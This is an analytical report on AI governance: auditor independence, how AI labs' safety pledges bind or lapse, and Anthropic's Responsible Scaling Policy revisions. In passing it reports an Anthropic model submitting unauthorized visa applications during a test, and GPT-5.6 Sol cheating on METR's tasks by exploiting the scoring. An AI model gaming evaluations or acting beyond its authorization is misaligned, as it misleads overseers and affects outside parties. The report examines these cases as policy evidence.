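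Desai describes an auditor that agrees to look at only a few of a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Competition could make this common. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. This argument also serves the auditor's own interests, but it seems right. If a two-week audit and a three-month audit earn the same label, a developer in a hurry will buy the two-week one.

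The December deadlines do not clarify what counts as independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The same announcement calls the board committee independent but does not use that word for the auditor. This may be loose drafting, since the Accord refers to an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But while anyone can check whether an auditor is external by looking up who owns it, checking whether it is independent requires a rule that defines independence.

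A developer cannot confer the status by itself. If the six signatories agreed that the consultancy was independent, it would have that status among them. But if hospitals and insurers thought it favoured the developer that paid it, they would not accept it as independent and would have no reason to rely on its report. So it matters whose acceptance is required, and the Accord leaves this open too.

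"Incident" raises the same problem. The status rule is fairly clear, since the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it. But an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department during a test, and whether that counts as an incident depends on the base rule. If an incident requires actual harm, a few unwanted forms may not qualify. If a near miss is enough, the answer depends on what would have happened had officials approved the applications. If an incident is any action the developer did not authorise, the forms probably qualify even if a clerk deleted them at once. A company that adopts the broadest definition will report the most incidents and may look like the most dangerous developer, so companies have a reason to choose a narrow one.

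### Does a status need a declaration?

Hindriks and Guala think that Searle exaggerates the difference between constitutive and regulative rules. In their view, a constitutive rule is an ordinary rule of conduct plus a new word. They start with the rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. Introducing the word "property" splits this into a base rule, that land is the property of whoever first occupied it, and a status rule, that the owner of a property has the right to its exclusive use. Everyone behaves exactly as before, and deleting the word gives back the original rule. The word is useful because, in practice, property involves a long list of rights that would be tiresome to repeat.

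The phrase "independent auditor" can be removed in the same way, leaving a rule such as "if a firm that had no part in designing the controls finds a serious fault in them, fix it before launch."

Hindriks and Guala say in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that institutions are rules in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action.

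They explain this with a fable about two peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze cattle on opposite sides of a river. When the river dries up, either can use any piece of land. If both graze the same piece, they fight and each gets 0. If only one grazes it, that one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get 1. If each side privately tosses a coin to decide whether to graze, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each side averages (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1, which is no better than never grazing.

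But they can use the dry riverbed as a signal, with the Nuer grazing only north of it and the Dinka only south. If half of the disputed land lies on each side, each people averages (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Neither gains by breaking this rule, since a Dinka herder who crosses to the north gets 0 instead of 1, and one who leaves southern land empty gets 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because both sides base their actions on the same outside signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

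On this account, a written rule that nobody follows is not an institution. A 1799 French law against women wearing trousers was still on the books in 2010, although nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. On some American highways the official limit is 65 miles per hour, but the police mostly ignore drivers who go a little faster, so the effective limit is about 75. Similarly, an AI lab's written rule could be that outsiders test every model, while its effective rule is that they test a model if there is time.

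Regular behaviour isn't enough either. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, the two fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This is an equilibrium, but the butterflies, unlike humans, can't write their rule down or replace it. Hindriks and Guala think the ability to represent a rule in symbols is what turns an equilibrium into an institution.

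The dispute affects what to look for when deciding whether a norm exists. In his later work Searle argued that people create every institutional fact by representing it as existing, much as an official declares two people married. That suggests looking for an act that confers the status, such as issuing a certificate or publishing a list of approved auditors. For Guala and Hindriks, a declaration is just one way of getting people to converge on an equilibrium. If tribal elders announce that the north is for the Nuer, the announcement can divide the land as well as a river can, but only because it leads each side to expect the other to comply. On their view, a firm could become an independent auditor without anyone declaring it one, if developers fixed the faults it found, boards read its reports and customers relied on them. A White House list of approved auditors would not give the firms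 on it that status if everyone ignored the list.

Their account seems better for established practices, and it keeps people from mistaking a certificate for a norm. But AI developers have had little time to settle into matching behaviour, and what has settled covers only cases that have already come up. Nobody can tell from past practice whether a firm that audits a developer's finances may also audit its models when no developer has tried it. Someone has to announce an answer, and everyone else has to go along with it. A new norm among the labs therefore probably needs both an announcement and matching behaviour.

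Searle also thinks that a status gives people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Guala and Hindriks represent such a reason as a penalty for breaking the rule, which could be a fine, guilt or other people's resentment. This is a good way to predict whether a developer will comply, but it does not explain why a breach would wrong anybody. Guala and Hindriks do not claim that it does, since they deliberately leave open where duties come from.

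### How strangers can punish together

Shared definitions may matter even more for punishing breaches than for recognising them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, argue in *What Is Law?* (2012) that a society can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer, provided its members share a way of classifying conduct as wrongful.

In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cheat either of them. The seller can withstand losing one buyer but not both, so a boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join. A buyer who boycotts gives up trade with a seller who may never have cheated *him*. The buyers have their own ideas about what counts as cheating, and neither can be sure what the other thinks. A buyer who is certain that the seller has behaved badly may still do nothing, because he doubts that the other buyer will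 see it the same way.

Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies the seller's conduct as wrongful or not, but has no power to punish anyone. The buyers will boycott when it finds wrongdoing if each expects the other to do so, and if both care enough about future protection to accept the losses from a boycott now. The classification must also be close enough to each buyer's own view of wrongdoing that he is better off supporting it than going without it. The institution therefore has to look somewhat like a court. If its reasoning were secret or changed constantly, buyers could not predict its decisions, and if it always favoured one buyer, the other would stop taking part.

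*Law without the State* (2013) applies the theory to medieval Iceland, which for more than three centuries had laws and courts but no king, army or police. An official, the lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws each summer at the national assembly. Courts made up of farmers decided cases, but the winner had to enforce the judgment himself, with whatever help he could get from family and neighbours. If the loser defied the court, it could outlaw him, and then anyone could kill him without penalty and nobody could lawfully shelter him. The judges made it clear to thousands of scattered farmers whom they were all entitled to act against, and left the enforcement to them.

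Iceland also shows how such a system can fail. A poor man with a good case often needed a powerful friend to enforce it. By the thirteenth century a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies and were fighting one another, and in the 1260s the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway. A shared classification works best when no single wrongdoer is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and it isn't clear that this is true of the AI industry.

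If Hadfield and Weingast are right, a shared definition of an independent audit is most needed by those who might stop dealing with a developer that hadn't had one, such as customers, insurers, investors and employees. Suppose a developer skips the audit for a small update. A hospital considers this a breach, but a bank thinks the update is too minor to need an audit. Each might have suspended its contract if the other had done so too, but neither does, and the developer keeps both contracts.

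### Three measurements of the same model

How an evaluator defines success can change a result even when everyone agrees about the facts. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated on some of the tasks, getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

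Suppose developers had agreed not to release any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a human working week, until it had extra safeguards. Given the same test results, they could release GPT-5.6 Sol at once if they counted cheating as failure, but would have to wait under either of the other two counting methods. If the limit were 100 hours, they could also release it at once if they left the cheating out.

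There are decent arguments for each way of counting. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do an engineer's job should treat cheating as failure, because an employer wants the work done. But under a safety rule, this would make a model that is better at getting round tests look less capable and therefore safer. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because a model that finds a bug in a scoring program has not shown that it could do several weeks of honest work. Leaving out the suspect attempts avoids both mistakes, but it discards evidence about the behaviour people are most worried about.

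METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test is therefore too imprecise for a 40-hour limit, whichever way one counts. A lower limit would help with precision but would not settle which way to count. At 16 hours, the model would still pass under one method and fail under the other two.

A threshold rule therefore has to specify which tasks to include, how to treat cheating and who decides whether an attempt was cheating. Developers would also have to agree on these before seeing the results. Otherwise a company can pick the count that lets it launch and truthfully say its model was under the limit.

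### Promises too vague to break

The developers' own safety frameworks would be the natural place to settle such questions in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, working for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

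The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's, and that of the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that many of the gaps are not due to a lack of knowledge about what to write. But Stelling and colleagues note that some of the best provisions come from companies outside the leading five, which may find it easier to make promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

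The low scores themselves are easy to overinterpret, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and other industries had decades to develop the practices in it. The researchers scored only what the frameworks contained, so a careless company with a long document might outscore a careful one with a short document. Some scores depend on judgement, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are also somewhat out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

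Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them, a finding that does not depend much on the scores. Many of the frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to the most important steps, such as pausing development. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, the company "may" notify them. If xAI told nobody in such a case, it would break the February commitment but still comply with the August version.

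Google DeepMind made a similar change to one of its thresholds. An earlier version described a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version refers only to substantial acceleration compared with historical rates, so outsiders no longer have a specific figure to argue about. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model may no longer cross the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed.

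Outside audits don't solve this problem if their terms are equally loose. Anthropic's framework committed it to have a third party review roughly once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and an evaluator whose report the developer can edit can hardly be called independent, even if it counts as external.

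A company can say precisely what its current test is and still be free to change it. The best defence of vague wording is that nobody yet knows which tests will be useful, and a company that commits to a bad test may waste effort or feel safer than it should. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be appropriate if a framework's purpose is to help a company learn. But a company could get that flexibility by publishing each change with its reasons, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, so that even people who dislike a change can tell that it happened. Precision matters more now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, because it is still unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

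### Who could write the definitions?

The signatories are the obvious candidates to define these terms. They already plan to meet and set standards, and Business Standard notes that the Accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. They also know their models better than anyone else, and each would find it awkward to reject a definition it had helped write. But members' consent gives an industry forum standing only with those members, and they have an interest in definitions that all of them already meet. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers have to accept the classification because they do the punishing, and a definition written only by sellers may be too far from the buyers' views to be useful to them. Giving customers and insurers votes would help, though it would probably slow the forum down.

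A professional or standards body would have more distance from the developers. Accountants have spent decades working out what independence requires of an auditor who depends on the client for fees. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI systems, to offer a product that pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A body like this gets its standing from its record and fair procedures, and sometimes from the power to expel members who do poor work. A state can add legal force by registering auditors. Such a body could probably write a good base rule for "independent" quite soon. But Desai admits that experience with controls and evidence does not qualify someone to judge how a model behaves, so accountants should not decide what counts as "tested".

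Specialist evaluators such as METR are better placed to do that. Nobody appointed METR to measure time horizons, but people throughout the industry cite its figures, a small example of the stable matching behaviour that Hindriks and Guala describe. Its standing comes from its expertise and its willingness to publish awkward results, including three incompatible numbers for the same model. But there are few such evaluators, and they need developers' permission to examine a model before release. A developer that disliked one evaluator's definition of cheating could invite a different evaluator.

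A government agency could not be replaced so easily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that relies on private assessors. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The framework also includes a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could launch anyway. A model that CAISI lacked the staff to finish evaluating could then count as having been through the process, just like one that had passed, unless the rules distinguished between them.

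An agency gets its standing from the law, and ultimately from voters, who can only judge its definitions if they can read them. In September 2026, the coalition ARI organised was still asking the White House to publish the framework officials use to review frontier models. Officials and developers may have agreed on what "tested" means, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a model cannot use an unpublished definition.

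## Who is bound when a company makes a promise, and can it release itself?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment. Some people who had relied on it said Anthropic had broken a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had not worked there in 2023, said the company had always been free to change its policy. Which view is right depends on who made the promise, whether anyone received it, and who could cancel it.

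### Companies as persons

The philosopher Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a company can be a moral person because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules that determine when a decision by the people on it counts as the company's. If an Anthropic engineer tells a friend that the company will never release a dangerous model, she is only giving her opinion. If the board adopts the same statement by its usual procedure, the company has committed itself, even if one of the directors who voted for it was not paying attention.

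Greg Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI, although Sam Altman is its chief executive. On French's view, OpenAI made a promise only if its rules let Brockman commit the company or if it later adopted what he had signed. OpenAI's agreement to the December deadlines suggests that it did adopt the Accord.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group sometimes has to hold a judgement that most of its members reject. They offered this as a reply to sceptics who think "the company decided" just means that certain people decided.

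Suppose a developer has three directors, and its safety framework requires it to delay releasing a model if the model crosses a danger threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. Otherwise, the developer releases the model. The directors vote as follows.

| Director | Does the model cross the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
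| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but well guarded, and Carla thinks the safeguards are poor but the model is too weak to need them. Yet the board has found, by two votes to one, that each condition for a delay holds, and has then voted by the same margin for release.

Pettit discusses a courtroom version in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore vote for a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because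 it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for what it does.

The votes can be months apart. The board might find in March that the model crosses the threshold, find in May that the safeguards are inadequate, and vote in June to release it. An auditor who read the minutes would conclude that the company ignores its own findings, and nobody could predict what it would do next from the reasons it had given.

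The board can resolve this in two simple ways. After debating, the members can each vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit treats these as rival interpretations of what it means for a group to decide by discussion. If the three directors vote on the conclusion, they release the model but can't cite the board's findings as their reason. If they vote on the premises, they delay the model, although two of them think it should be released.

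Other voting procedures can have the same problem as majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on logically connected questions, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it counts every member equally, treats every question alike and accepts any combination of opinions. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions, for instance by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. List and Pettit infer that the group needs its own procedure for forming judgements. When the board follows such a procedure, "we should delay" is the board's judgement, since only Ada holds it personally. List and Pettit think that if the board can form judgements and act on them over time, it is an agent that can make promises and be held responsible for breaking them.

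A company that adopts an "if-then" safety framework promises to vote on the premises. It decides in advance what follows from certain findings, and its officers are then supposed to argue only about whether the findings are true. If the company instead asks its executives to weigh everything shortly before launch, it has gone back to voting on the conclusion.

### Only the people in the roles

The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks that nothing in such examples requires a group agent. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Institutions*, discusses one in which a three-person committee will give a professor tenure if she is excellent at teaching, research and administration. Each member thinks she is excellent at only two. If they vote on tenure directly, she loses. If they vote on each task and base the decision on those votes, she gets tenure as long as a majority finds her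 excellent at each. Defenders of group agency describe the second method as collective reasoning. Miller replies that both methods are voting devices that individuals have agreed to use, and that only the individual members reason, each working out what follows from the votes.

List and Pettit accept that a group acts only through its members, so this is a good reply to people who believe a board has a separate mind of its own, but not to them. The remaining dispute is whether one also needs to treat the board as something that can have obligations.

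Individualists have a stronger point about how people behave once they know the procedure. Ben wants to release the model and can see that a vote on the premises will delay it, so he votes insincerely that the model doesn't cross the threshold. The board finds by two votes to one that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and the company releases the model. Someone who looked at the individual members would ask why Ben voted as he did, whereas someone who thought of the board as a single reasoner would record a finding that the model was fairly harmless.

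Real frameworks create the same temptation. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that this was one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting the policy.

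Kirk Ludwig, another individualist, tries to explain how an organisation can seem to outlive its members. According to the Stanford entry, he treats "the Supreme Court" as a description like "the President", which refers to whoever holds the office at the time. The Court's actions on a given day are the actions of the justices then in office. On this account, "OpenAI promised" means that the people who then held the relevant positions promised, in a way those positions allowed.

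On both views, a new chief executive should ordinarily keep a promise the company made under her predecessor. If the company is an agent, it made the promise and still exists, so it still owes performance, just as it still owes its debts. If only role-holders have obligations, the new chief executive could object that she never promised anything. Miller and Ludwig can sensibly reply that she accepted a job with commitments already attached to it. A new mayor likewise cannot cancel the city's contracts just because her predecessor signed them.

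They differ more if the role itself disappears. Suppose a developer promised that its safety officer could veto any launch, and a new board abolishes the post. On the group-agent view, the company still owes everyone a veto or at least an explanation. An individualist has to find a person who inherited the duty, which may be the board, although the directors never promised to exercise a veto themselves. The group-agent view seems better at telling outsiders whom to hold to a promise, particularly when they have no idea who drafted it. But it also lets the people inside blame "the company", and individualism is more useful for finding out who voted for the breach. List and Pettit themselves want to hold both the group and its members responsible. (If one person controls the company, there may be little difference between the group's judgement and his.)

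Anthropic's revision illustrates this. Karnofsky did not make the 2023 commitment, so any duty he had to respect it came with his job. Anthropic cannot use that excuse, because it made the commitment itself.

### Whom does a public pledge address?

A shared practice can oblige a developer to test its models because the participants accept a rule requiring it, and the obligation fades if they stop accepting that rule. A developer that promises to test owes the testing to someone, the promisee, and normally stays bound until it does the testing or the promisee releases it. Suppose a lab promises a hospital that it will test a model, and then every lab gives up testing. The hospital still has its claim, even though the norm has gone. If the hospital had instead released the lab while the norm was still accepted, the lab would have been free of the promise, but other labs could still have criticised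 it for breaking the norm.

Rawls thought that promising was a practice. T. M. Scanlon disagreed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each holding a weapon that the other threw across. They signal that each will return the other's weapon. If one throws first and the other walks off with both weapons, the one who walks off has done wrong, even though they share no practice of promising.

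Scanlon's explanation is that people have a reason to want assurance about what others will do. Suppose I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something unless you agree to my not doing it. I know you want this assurance, I mean to give it, and we both know all this. Under Scanlon's principle, roughly, I must then do it unless you consent to my not doing it or I have some special justification. He also describes a weaker duty. If I lead you, even carelessly, to expect something, and you stand to lose a lot by relying on it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning might be enough for the weaker duty but not for the stronger one, because the promisee wanted the thing done, not just a forecast of whether it would be.

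It is hard to say who the promisee of a public safety pledge is. The public is a natural candidate, since a dangerous model could hurt anyone, but most people have never heard of these pledges, and a company can hardly have given them an assurance they don't know about. The public also couldn't release the company, because there is no way for everyone to agree to it. A pledge to humanity would therefore be stricter than any other promise, even if it turned out to be foolish. A government might claim to waive the pledge for its own citizens, but nobody has given President Trump, for example, the power to waive a claim held by a hospital in Brazil.

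More plausibly, the promisees are particular people who wanted the assurance and got it. Because of the pledge, a researcher may have taken a job, a customer may have signed a contract, or an official may have put off a regulation. Each could waive only their own claim, so a company that wanted a complete release would need a waiver from all of them.

If a pledge has no promisee, it looks more like a New Year's resolution that someone announces at a party. The other guests may tease him if he breaks it, but he hasn't wronged them. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

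### What co-signers owe one another

The signatories of a joint document might owe it to each other to keep its promises even if they owe the public nothing. Margaret Gilbert has the best-known account of how this could work. In *Walking Together* (1990) she considers two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to call her back, whereas a stranger who merely happened to be walking beside her would not be.

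Gilbert thinks the difference is that the companions have a *joint commitment*. Each has openly expressed readiness to commit with the other to walking as a body, and both know this. A person can drop a private decision whenever she likes, but the parties to a joint commitment created it together, so they have to rescind it together. Until they do, each owes the others their part. This obligation, which Gilbert does not regard as specifically moral, gives the parties standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke anyone who doesn't.

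If the Accord is a joint commitment, Meta cannot leave it just by announcing a change of mind, and Google is entitled to ask why Meta's auditor hasn't started work. Some of the evidence supports this reading. The six executives signed the same page on the same day, and their companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which none of them can do alone. But each company is supposed to build its own controls and hire its own auditor, which is compatible with six separate resolutions that happen to have the same wording. A good test would be whether a signatory that wanted to withdraw asked the others to release it or simply told them it was leaving.

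Gilbert also holds that people who enter a joint commitment under pressure still have obligations to one another, which many of her critics find hard to accept. This could matter for the Accord, since some officials who deal with its signatories can also investigate them or buy from them.

Even on the most generous reading, joint commitment protects the companies that made it rather than the people who might be hurt. No company can release itself alone, but the six could unanimously release each other without asking those people. If Trump signed as a party and not just a witness, the companies would need his agreement too, though a president who wants them to move faster would presumably give it.

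### Anthropic takes back a pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides measures into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic thinks would keep the risk of catastrophe low but says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Williams and Freund point out that security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only on the second list.

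Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argued that if one of them paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies were finished. Federal politics had turned against regulation. A single company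 might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards in a way that made them easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The company replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also said it would try not to lower a goal merely because it had missed it, which at least limits the reasons for which it may release itself.

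Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change more bluntly. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He thinks rigid commitments are hard to get right in a field that changes so fast, and that a bad one can make it harder to do the right thing later. He credits the old policy's success to the embarrassment that falling short would have caused, and doubts that many departments would otherwise have cooperated on making the models harder to misuse. In the terms of this report's first section, Karnofsky thinks a norm can be effective without being obligating.

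Few of his critics argue that Anthropic should have kept its word whatever happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks it was better to drop the commitment openly than to break it silently later. But he also thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and must accept the consequences even if the decision was right. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable but that Anthropic should still answer for abandoning it.

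People disagree about what Anthropic promised. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz reproduces an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since replied, in the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he meant the policy's lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Another participant in that discussion wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that this was probably true of some people, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

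Habryka's best argument is that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. This is nearly Hobbes's point about being bound to oneself. But it goes slightly too far, because a promise that can be revised only by a fixed procedure still rules out some conduct. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. So it may not ignore the current text or change it in secret, but it may use this procedure to drop any commitment without the agreement of anyone outside its own governance.

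Whether that was enough depends on what each person had been told. Someone who read the policy carefully, including the parts about revision, was assured that Anthropic would pause unless it first changed the policy. Anthropic probably owed that person a warning, and gave one before it faced the choice. A researcher who took the job because a manager said flatly that Anthropic would pause has a stronger claim under Scanlon's principle, and publishing a new document doesn't cancel that claim. Anthropic could object that the manager had no power to commit the company. But if many employees say the same thing for years and the company doesn't correct them, outsiders can reasonably take it as the company's word. Williams and Freund, who came to support the new policy on balance, agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

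The collective action argument is a good reason not to make such a promise again, but a weaker excuse for breaking one that someone else relied on, because an AI company could easily have predicted the competition it faced after 2023.

Anthropic has revised the policy again since February, according to its page of past versions, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This takes one decision away from the managers, but the trust still cannot veto a change to the policy itself.

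### Promises that lapse when a rival moves

The old pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through three versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then acknowledge the danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

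The third version reverses the starting point, so Anthropic now begins with the lower level of safeguards and promises to do more in certain circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

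Other developers have similar clauses. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, describes two. OpenAI's second framework, published in April 2025, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at one of its two highest risk levels without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' released models already pose. Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely" enable a threat can have a similar effect.

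A company that uses a clause like this does not break its promise, because the condition was always part of it. People who read the promise knew, or could have known, what they were relying on. A company is therefore more honest when it makes a conditional promise than when it makes an absolute one that it expects to rewrite under pressure. But some clauses leave more to the company's own judgement than others. Anyone can check whether a rival has released a model, and it is fairly easy to check whether the rival has published its safeguards, but only Anthropic knows whether it still believes it has a significant lead.

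The wording of the trigger also matters. Suppose two developers each promise to keep their safeguards until another developer releases a dangerous model without any. Neither can relax first, so both promises hold until a third company releases such a model. Now suppose each promise lapses when another developer is *about to* release one. If the two suspect each other, both can relax at once and truthfully say they kept their promises, although neither would have gone first. Anthropic's second version had this kind of trigger. OpenAI's trigger requires an actual release, which makes it safer in this respect, but it offers little protection if there is always a third company that has promised nothing.

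### Changes that nobody announced

When a company changes its pledge, a promisee can object, leave or stop relying on the pledge only if she knows about the change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how often promisees don't know about such changes.

Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 in all, along with what each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two labelled versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it was worded, what the company would disclose or what would follow. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would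 learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Usually they would not. The companies had published some account of their changes for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent on Zhu's strict measure and 30% on his lenient one. The difference comes from changes that a company had partly announced, for example by mentioning that it had revised its safeguard requirements without explaining which ones or how. The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

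Of the commitments that changed materially between versions, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all changes. These counts can't show whether a new commitment to publish a report makes up for a lost commitment to pause.

On the strict measure, weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings, at 70% against 52%. On the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. So companies were about as likely to omit weakenings entirely as strengthenings, but more likely to mention weakenings only vaguely. Zhu does not infer any intent to conceal, and suggests that the people who write these summaries may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

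A company can be candid about the main change to a policy and still leave out many others. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it explained at length why it had dropped the pledge to pause. But it did not mention 58 of the revision's 86 material changes by a strict measure, or 27 by a lenient one. Those 27 included the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

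Zhu's most interesting example dates from October 2024, when Anthropic revised its 2023 commitment to pause if it could not comply with its own safety procedures. The revised passage instead said that the company would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. If he is right, Anthropic had dropped part of the pledge sixteen months before the 2026 argument about it. Anthropic could answer that it still described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, but that description could mislead a reader who relied on it and did not compare the passages.

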